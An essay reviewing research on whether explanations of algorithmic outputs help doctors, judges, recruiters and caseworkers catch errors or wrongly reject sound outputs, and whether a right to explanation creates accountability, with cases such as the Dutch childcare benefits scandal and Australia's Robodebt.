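An interpretable model shows the decision-maker the actual calculation, which might avoid these problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them.

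The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but it made the model badly overvalue a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how far they departed from the prediction.

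Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the unusual apartment because the numbers overloaded them with information. When the fourth experiment added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting the model's output. That skill would help an auditor understand the model, but it did not help these people notice when the model was wrong.

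### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

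The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew birds well could probably tell when the AI had misidentified one, but people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for overruling the AI, with or without an explanation. Human review may therefore catch the fewest errors on the tasks where an organisation most wants the system's help.

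The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI such as language models. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

This time, people improved more on their solo performance when the AI gave an explanation. That is the best pooled evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people catch errors. People can also improve by following a good system more often, as the recruiter did. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

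### Doctors advised by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary prose, which a doctor might find easier to judge than a marked X-ray. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, some alone and others with advice from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

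Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their data support this only weakly. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses. 80% of them were right, compared with 75% in the plain format, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning had slightly better advice to follow. In one analysis that adjusted for this, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. Another analysis, limited to cases that GPT-4 got equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant benefit, though it left out cases in which the advice may have mattered most.

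When both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format, so the reasoning seems to have made no difference. With a third format, which listed five possible diagnoses and a short justification for each, they followed the wrong top answer 80.0% of the time, even though doctors often use such lists to keep an open mind.

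### Making people think before they see the answer

One theory is that people take a system's explanations as a sign that it is competent, and then follow it out of habit without assessing each explanation. If so, better explanations won't help much unless something makes people think about them.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people's habits as they make a decision. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or choose their own answer first.

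When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explained suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so even the improved version left people much worse off than if they had never seen the wrong advice. (Nobody saw the suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from explaining them.)

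Cognitive forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without. People also found the versions with cognitive forcing more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the versions they liked and trusted most. An employer that chose software based on recruiters' preferences might therefore pick the version that led to the most over-reliance.

Deciding first also seems to have helped people in the apartment experiments. In the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected every participant's own estimates before introducing the model, and participants who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This gives employers another reason to have recruiters record their own judgment before they see a score.

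### Making errors cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) theorize instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the system's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

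Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted route to the AI's chosen exit, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It did reduce it in the largest mazes, where solving the maze alone was hard but following a line was easy.

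The other studies support the theory. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to check, such as a highlighted line instead of written directions like "left, up, right". People also followed wrong answers less often when they earned more for being right.

If a system's suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, anyone who sees the route drawn can tell that it is wrong. Few explanations of automated decisions reveal errors so directly. A recruiter who reads that an employment gap lowered an applicant's score by 25 points can't tell from the number whether the score is a mistake. But if the explanation says that the applicant "has no relevant degree", she can check the résumé in seconds. Developers could therefore help decision-makers more by pointing to the record behind each reason than by calculating the reason's weight more precisely, although checking records would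 catch only factual errors.

### Training and second opinions

Training alone does not seem to be enough for people to catch a system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary advice from ChatGPT-4o, and half could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of six cases. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The course may still have helped, because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

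A later trial gave trained doctors more specific help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light generated by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

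The traffic light shows a doctor which recommendations to doubt but doesn't explain why, so it works like a second opinion. It probably helps only if the other models make different mistakes. If all four had learned the same wrong pattern, the light would be green even when the recommendation was wrong.

### How far the results apply to clinics and courts

Many of these experiments used online workers and everyday tasks. Buçinca and colleagues chose a task about meals partly because judges and clinicians are difficult and expensive to recruit. Expertise offers some protection, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced.

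In that study, doctors first saw 10 correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 more cases in which 12 of the suggestions were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool with that error rate. Doctors using a more accurate tool would see fewer errors, but they might also become less alert to them.

Clinical experiments also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language-model support use fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor reading a written case can't examine the patient again or ask a colleague, either of which might expose an error. She also doesn't have other patients waiting, and some of the studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* link over-reliance to time pressure.

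*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, is more reassuring. It found that the notes of doctors who had a language model's help could not be reliably told apart from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the model's assessments. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

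The results are harder to apply to courts. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and a recruiter can reread the résumé, but a judge can't check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. She can check the inputs, such as the 12 arrests in Loomis's file. If she detains a defendant because of a high score, she will usually never find out whether he would have offended if released, so she has little chance to learn from experience when the scores are wrong.

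## Why do decision-makers reject outputs that have been explained?

Decision-makers also reject correct outputs, which is the opposite mistake to over-reliance. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people. A good explanation can help someone who rejects an output because she doesn't understand it, but people have many other reasons for rejecting outputs, and some are sound. Much of the best evidence comes from tools that gave little or no explanation, so conclusions about what a better explanation would have changed rest partly on inference.

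### Losing trust after a visible mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as admissions officers for a business school. Participants used data on past students, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each had done. In a practice round, some participants saw how a statistical model's 15 predictions compared with the true results. Others saw this comparison for their own predictions or for both, and a control group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

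People who had watched a model make predictions were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even though people's errors were at least 15% larger than the model's. Across five such studies, the 741 people who saw both the model's and a person's predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, although 83% of them saw it do better. Participants seem to have forgiven people's mistakes more easily than the model's. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's results lowered confidence in that person in only one.

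Explaining each prediction would not have removed the errors, and warning people about errors in advance doesn't seem to be enough to get them to use a model either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers told participants that a model's estimates of students' test results were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged. When they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and those people changed the estimates by less than 5 percentiles on average. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people used the model.

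Letting people adjust a model's output slightly did more to win their acceptance than frank disclosure did. But it would probably also make them more willing to use a bad model, so a hospital could win doctors over to an untrustworthy tool by allowing token adjustments. This kind of control is also hard to offer in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a judge should detain someone, because the outcome can't be adjusted slightly.

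People take the size of an AI's errors into account. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants saw the AI's past error beforehand, and that the aversion disappeared as this error got smaller.

### The belief that a case is unique

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to use health care from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. The main cause was "uniqueness neglect", a worry that the machine would overlook a patient's unusual circumstances. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. In the same data, though, people clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew it performed better.

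Longoni and colleagues report that participants' resistance to medical AI, which they showed when imagining themselves as patients, disappeared when they chose for someone else or when the AI only supported a human doctor. Both conditions apply to a doctor who receives a system's output, so the experiments are weak evidence about doctors.

There is better evidence that judges have a similar worry. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a tool that predicts reconviction. About half objected that it ignored the defendant's humanity, and one said that "cookie cutter justice doesn't work".

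A judge who raises that objection may think the tool has missed something about this defendant, and a list of its inputs could show whether she is right. In Longoni's experiments, resistance also disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised. The judge may instead mean that she has a duty to sentence the person in front of her, whatever people with similar records tend to do, and even a perfect explanation of the statistics wouldn't answer that.

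### Overestimating how well we understand people

People can't directly observe how a doctor reasons, just as they can't see inside the algorithms they often call black boxes. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks a skin scan for cancer, then had them write out the steps. People's confidence in their understanding fell more for the doctor than for the algorithm, which suggests they had overestimated how well they understood doctors. This overestimate made them more reluctant to use the algorithm.

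A better explanation can largely remove this reason for rejecting an output. A short description of how the algorithm compares a mole with known harmless and cancerous ones made people more willing to use it. In a test with Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app, adding a few words about the comparison raised the share of viewers who clicked from 3.3% to 6.4%.

The description left out how often the app was right, so it might have attracted just as many people to an inaccurate app. The participants were also members of the public. A radiologist may well have the same illusion about her colleagues, but she can ask them questions.

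### Conflict with professional knowledge

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. In each, the radiologists formed their own view before looking at an AI tool's result, which came without reasons and often differed from theirs.

In the bone-age department, doctors judge whether a child's skeleton is developing normally by comparing an X-ray of the hand with reference images for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as 6 years and 4 months, which was more precise than the doctors' method allowed. They couldn't tell which bones had influenced its estimate, and in the cases the researchers observed, they rarely changed their minds. In published tests, the tool's results matched specialists' judgments of whether development was normal more than 95% of the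 time, but that didn't help a doctor decide whether the tool was right about a particular child.

Breast radiologists, who saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, mostly dismissed the marks their AI tool put on the images. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI results in their final judgments. They worked through each disagreement with the tool until they could accept its result, overrule it or combine it with their own view. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, one lung radiologist pressed the technician for its results before reluctantly finishing without them.

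An explanation could help with conflicts like these. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that clinicians need to understand how a model reaches its recommendations to decide whether to keep or change their own judgment. The bone-age algorithm could produce a map of the areas that mattered most, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature. Even so, the lung radiologists managed without explanations, and a breast radiologist with three minutes per patient might not have time to read one. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations may enable professionals to use AI results but can't guarantee that they will.

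Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar want to avoid the problem by giving AI and radiologists separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence", Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Separate roles might spare doctors many of these conflicts, but doctors would be unable to catch the system's errors in the cases it handled alone.

### Information the model lacks

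A decision-maker may reject an output because they have information the model lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The tool labels some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating.

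The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers sent 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but only 57% of those labelled that way by mistake.

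The call workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the first group opened a case for more than half of the families, compared with 15% in the second. The call workers had never learned about the fault, but they had heard the calls, could read the original records, and had done the job before the tool existed.

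These results are encouraging, but workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. Also, a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, and even the correctly calculated score may not match the true risk to the child.

The tool gave no reasons and didn't display its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying them might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers to trust the summary and stop reading the records. No explanation could have shown workers how the phone call would have affected the model's output, because the call wasn't among its inputs. An explanation is still useful if it makes it obvious that the call was left out.

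### Role and responsibility

Pennsylvania's risk tool is simple enough for anyone to follow. It adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, to a maximum of 18. But after years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the scores. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the sentencing form now has the words "Additional Information" in place of a score, to suggest that the judge order a background report.

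Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed regularly looked at the tool's recommendation, and neither could recall it changing a decision. Some didn't know where the recommendation appeared on the form. Others didn't find the reports useful, since in many counties a judge could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so".

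A better explanation might have won over a few judges, since one wanted to see "the math". But it would not have made the reports quicker or more useful, or changed how judges saw their role. One said at the start of the interview that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot".

Angèle Christin of Stanford University found a similar gap between official and actual use in *Algorithms in practice* (2017), which compares criminal courts with newsrooms. Many of the judges and prosecutors she studied did not use their risk tools, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Some distrusted tools made by for-profit companies. A former prosecutor complained that "the output is only as good as the input" and called the input controversial. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of four large US criminal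 courts, notes that other field research has consistently found this gap, with some court staff using the scores more than others.

Judges also take the blame for their decisions. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, a newspaper can name her, but if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody will ever know. She therefore has a reason to reject a low risk score even if she understands it.

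*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how Kentucky gave bail judges a recommendation in some cases but not others, while the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, likely because judges who follow an official recommendation get less of the blame if things go wrong.

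Elections can also affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who committed new offences or missed court changed little. A clearer explanation of the score would not have removed the electoral pressure the judges were responding to.

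### When the explanation gives a reason to reject the output

Decision-makers sometimes reject an output because of what they learn from its explanation. One radiologist, guessing how the bone-age tool worked, said that if it was looking at the wrist bones, "we would maybe disagree with it". Wrist bones vary more between children, so some of the doctors gave them less weight. If a map had shown that the tool relied on them, the doctors would have had a better reason to reject its result.

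An explanation can also show that a model uses a factor it cannot lawfully consider, such as race. The decision-maker should then reject the output, even if the factor makes the output more accurate.

The most disputed factors are lawful and predictive but arguably unfair. Pennsylvania's tool gives defendants under 21 five points and those over 49 none. Young people do reoffend more often, but two of the judges in Pruss's study thought age was an unfair indicator because police stop young people from minorities more often. At sentencing, a judge may also think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. She can accept that the prediction is accurate and still refuse to use it as a reason for a longer sentence.

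In all these cases, a clearer explanation should produce more rejections. A company that judged its explanations by how often people accepted the output would count those rejections as failures.

A false explanation can also lead a decision-maker to reject a sound output. If a SHAP list wrongly listed age as a factor in a candidate's score, a recruiter might reject the score. A more faithful explanation would prevent that mistake.

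### Inferring what would have happened

To find out whether rejecting outputs improves decisions, researchers need to know what would have happened under the other decision, but they can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Comparing only released defendants would be misleading, because judges chose them for seeming safer.

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which makes one solution possible. Suppose three judges each receive 100 defendants with high risk scores, and the groups are alike.

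| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Released, then offended or missed court | 8 (20%) | 15 (25%) | 24 (30%) |

Every 20 additional releases raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points. If that pattern continued, a judge who released all 100 defendants would see 35 failures, so a judge who released high-scoring defendants at random should also expect a failure rate of roughly 35%. Judge A does much better, which suggests that she can tell which high scores to disregard. If 34% of the people she released had failed, her choices would have been barely better than random.

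To compare Judge A with the algorithm, researchers can estimate what would have happened if the court had released the 40 people with the lowest scores instead. This requires the failure rate at each score level, which they can estimate with the same method. The method is weakest at the last step, from 80 releases to 100. No judge in the example released everyone, so the estimate depends on the pattern continuing in a straight line.

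Employers also cannot see how applicants they never hired would have performed, but researchers can compare managers who choose from similar applicants. If managers overrule a hiring test because they know something useful, those who overrule it more often should hire better staff.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. They also found that the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Trusting every judge's overrides equally would therefore usually lead to worse decisions, but banning all overrides would lose the benefit of the more skilled judges.

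In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The more often managers appeared to hire against the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were on average. The companies introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could also compare hiring with and without it. Some exceptions may have been right, and managers may have more useful knowledge when they fill senior jobs, where a short test probably captures less of what matters.

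In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. A 2019 version of the paper adds that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

The Virginia judges departed systematically from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. Pruss notes that following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. Judges often declined to follow it. That leniency looks like an error if researchers measure only reoffending, but a judge who believes that young people deserve shorter sentences would call it the right decision. This defence is weaker at a bail hearing, where the main question is whether the defendant will offend or fail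 to return to court.

Overrides can also add bias. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. An explanation of the score could not have revealed this bias, because it was in how judges responded to the score.

The Allegheny call workers did better than most of these judges and managers, although researchers measured their success differently. The call workers could check the score against a phone call and the family's records. A bail judge who overrides a score may have little more to go on than an impression of the defendant, which can feel convincing even when it predicts nothing.

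### A test for a justified override

A judge can release a defendant for a bad reason and be lucky, so the result of one case can't show whether her override was justified. What matters is the reason she had at the time. Four questions help to assess it:

1. Does she know a specific fact that the tool left out or got wrong?
2. Is there good reason to think that this fact changes the risk being predicted, beyond what the tool has already counted?
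3. If she accepts the prediction, does the law let her give it less weight for another reason, such as fairness?
4. Would she do the same for any other defendant with the same facts?

An override is justified if the answers to the first two questions are yes, or if the answer to the third is yes. Either way, the answer to the fourth must also be yes.

Suppose a 20-year-old man is charged with burglary. A pretrial tool scores his risk of missing court at 9 out of 10, and the explanation lists his age, two missed court dates and a pending charge. The judge wants to release him.

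| Her reason | Is the override justified? |
|---|---|
| Hospital records show that he was in surgery on one of the missed dates | Yes. The tool counted something that doesn't show he is unreliable |
| His aunt has promised to drive him to court | Probably, if the tool doesn't count family support and the judge has reason to believe the aunt |
| He has no convictions | Not if the tool already counts convictions, because his clean record has already lowered the score |
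| He seems sincere | No, unless the judge's record shows that her impressions predict who returns |
| It is unfair to count his age against him | Only if the law lets her disregard age here, and she does so for every young defendant |
| She never trusts computer scores | No. This isn't a reason to doubt this score in particular |

The explanation is most useful for the second question. Without a list of what the tool counted, the judge could easily give the man credit twice for his clean record. But the list needs to include every input. If it included only the three factors that raised his score, she might assume the tool had ignored his record.

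The fourth question can't be answered from one file. The court would have to record each judge's reasons and compare her overrides across many defendants, including by race. It could also estimate whether the people she released against the tool's advice did better than people picked at random would have. If they consistently did, she might deserve some freedom to act on impressions she can't fully put into words.

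A judge can have a good reason to reject every score, including the low ones, for example if nobody has tested the tool on local defendants. But if she ignores the 9s because the tool is untested and still relies on the 2s to release people, she is applying the objection only when it suits her.

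## Do explanations make anyone accountable for a decision?

When a recruiter or judge misses a system's error, the affected person may be the only one left with a reason to look for it. Most defenders of a right to explanation have that person in mind. But Bovens defines accountability as requiring a forum that can question a decision-maker and impose consequences. An explanation supplies only some of the information such a forum would use.

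### The case for a right to explanation

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States that involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a hiring discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh asks in *The Right to Explanation* what would have happened if Behm's father had not been a lawyer. Probably nothing would have happened, because "red" doesn't tell an applicant what the test measures or why an employer thinks it matters.

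Vredenburgh starts with institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as welfare offices, courts and the labour market. She argues that these institutions are neither fair nor legitimate unless people can influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. She calls this ability "informed self-advocacy".

A borrower who wants to plan needs to know what generally leads people to repay their loans, while one who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know the rule that the lender applied and its reasons for having the rule. Someone rejected for a job because of her credit score, for example, can't object that credit scores are poor evidence of trustworthiness until she learns that the employer uses them that way. Few of the laws described so far require this much explanation, and Regulation B certainly doesn't.

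Detailed personal explanations would be expensive, so Vredenburgh would usually accept a general description of the rules, as long as people can consult experts for free. When Indiana automated its welfare system, some applicants received refusals that cited "failure to cooperate". They no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

Lawyers have reached a similar position from the text of the GDPR. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, argue that information is "meaningful" only if the person can act on it, for example by contesting the decision. At the least, it should let them tell whether they have a discrimination claim. If a technology can't provide what the law requires, organisations can't lawfully use it. Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, adds that the dispute over the right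 to explanation had obscured the GDPR's wider system of accountability, which includes rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

These rights depend on each other. As Vredenburgh concedes, someone who is told why they lost their benefits still needs an appeal to get them back, and an appeal is little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds for one.

Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases. Cordasco and Véliz give one possible reason in a 2026 article. To help people defend their interests, an explanation has to be true and open to independent checking. Meeting those conditions makes open-ended decisions, where nobody can state the criteria in advance, less accurate. For example, a company choosing a research director might choose worse if it could use only criteria it could list and prove. Cordasco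 and Véliz accept that people may still be owed an explanation on other grounds, such as legality or fairness.

This objection is reasonable for some jobs but weak for welfare payments, because legislation already sets the criteria, including what counts as income.

### The burden on the individual

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to information gives the illusion of a remedy. They point out that individual rights in privacy law have placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. Someone who wants to use an explanation has to request it, understand it, recognise a legal fault and meet a deadline, often while short of money or ill. Few Medicare Advantage refusals led to an appeal, although most appeals succeeded. Vredenburgh's free experts would help, but none of the automated-decision laws described so far provides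 them.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system does not give anyone the power to change it. Disclosure works only if somebody with power is willing to act on it.

The organisation under scrutiny writes the explanation itself. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) therefore distinguishes explanation from disclosure, the release of the original documents or data. Raw documents are harder to read, but the organisation has fewer opportunities to shape them, and journalists or lawyers can interpret them for everyone else.

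Metikoš (2025) notes in *A Procedural Sedative* that people can value being informed and heard even if it doesn't affect the result. A considerate explanation might therefore calm someone who has good reason to complain. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", so Metikoš overstates the law in writing that the GDPR gives people no right to an accurate explanation. But that right may not help people much if they can't check the explanation.

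### A truthful explanation of an unlawful refusal

Suppose David earns $3,000 a month from two part-time jobs and applies for a loan in the United States that requires a monthly income of $2,500. The lender's software counts only half of part-time earnings, so it credits him with $1,500 and rejects his application. His notice says "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

The reason is true and matches what the software calculated, but the refusal is still unlawful. Regulation B forbids lenders to discount income merely because it comes from part-time work. They may consider how likely a particular applicant's income is to continue, but this software never assessed that.

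David would probably not discover the violation from his notice. A fuller notice might read "we counted half your income because you work part-time". A lawyer would recognise that as an admission, but David might find it sensible. The lender might have data showing that part-time workers default more often, which would explain why the rule is in the model but would not make it lawful.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two problems in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). People may be unable to follow a model, or they may follow it and still not see why its rules are acceptable. An interpretable model solves only the first problem. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document the choices they made when they built the model, so that people can judge whether its rules are defensible.

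Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, wants lenders to justify their decisions to customers as well as explain them technically. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting the two, not a description of which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. A judge who follows an expert witness can't simply report that an expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that follows a credit score should be held to the same standard.

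Górski reads this requirement into the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from November 20, 2026. The directive entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of their data, while the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a similar duty applied to David's lender, the lender would have to give a legal basis for halving his income, and no such basis exists.

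But a lender can justify a refusal afterwards with a reason that played no part in it, such as a short credit history in David's file. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, which would also make them easier to invent. David therefore needs a faithful explanation as well as a justification, so that the lender has to defend the actual reason for the refusal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

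The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, many for suspected fraud. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was Dutch. Busuioc and colleagues report that the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt or broke up, and the authorities took thousands of children into foster care.

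Parents didn't know they had a risk score. The officials who reviewed their files weren't told what had raised the score, and people who challenged the system learned that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs. Others in government knew more. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in a public report that August.

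A truthful explanation could have exposed the discrimination much earlier. A parent or official who read "we selected your application partly because you are not Dutch" would have had an obvious reason to complain.

But many families were ruined by what happened after they were selected. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, even if only a small amount was missing. The tax authority could have explained this truthfully in one sentence. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that the law required full repayment, so a parent who understood her letter and appealed would probably have lost.

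Pressure from outside the authority ended the practice. A few lawyers, members of parliament and journalists spent years obtaining documents that the authority had not volunteered. The data protection authority used its investigative powers in 2020 to establish that using nationality was discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. These outsiders relied mainly on disclosure, in Busuioc's sense, and on the power to compel answers.

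### Robodebt

The calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple enough to do on paper. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much welfare. Their payments depended on what they earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and often treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

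Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it calculates that she was overpaid A$450 each time. Mia gets a demand for A$5,850 although she reported her income correctly.

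An explanation did help some people. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the department had handled their own case. But they often needed payslips from years earlier, which some no longer had.

By early 2017, journalists and campaigners had publicly explained what was wrong with averaging. That April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not decide whether the method was lawful. The scheme continued for more than two years after that, so opacity can't be the main reason it lasted.

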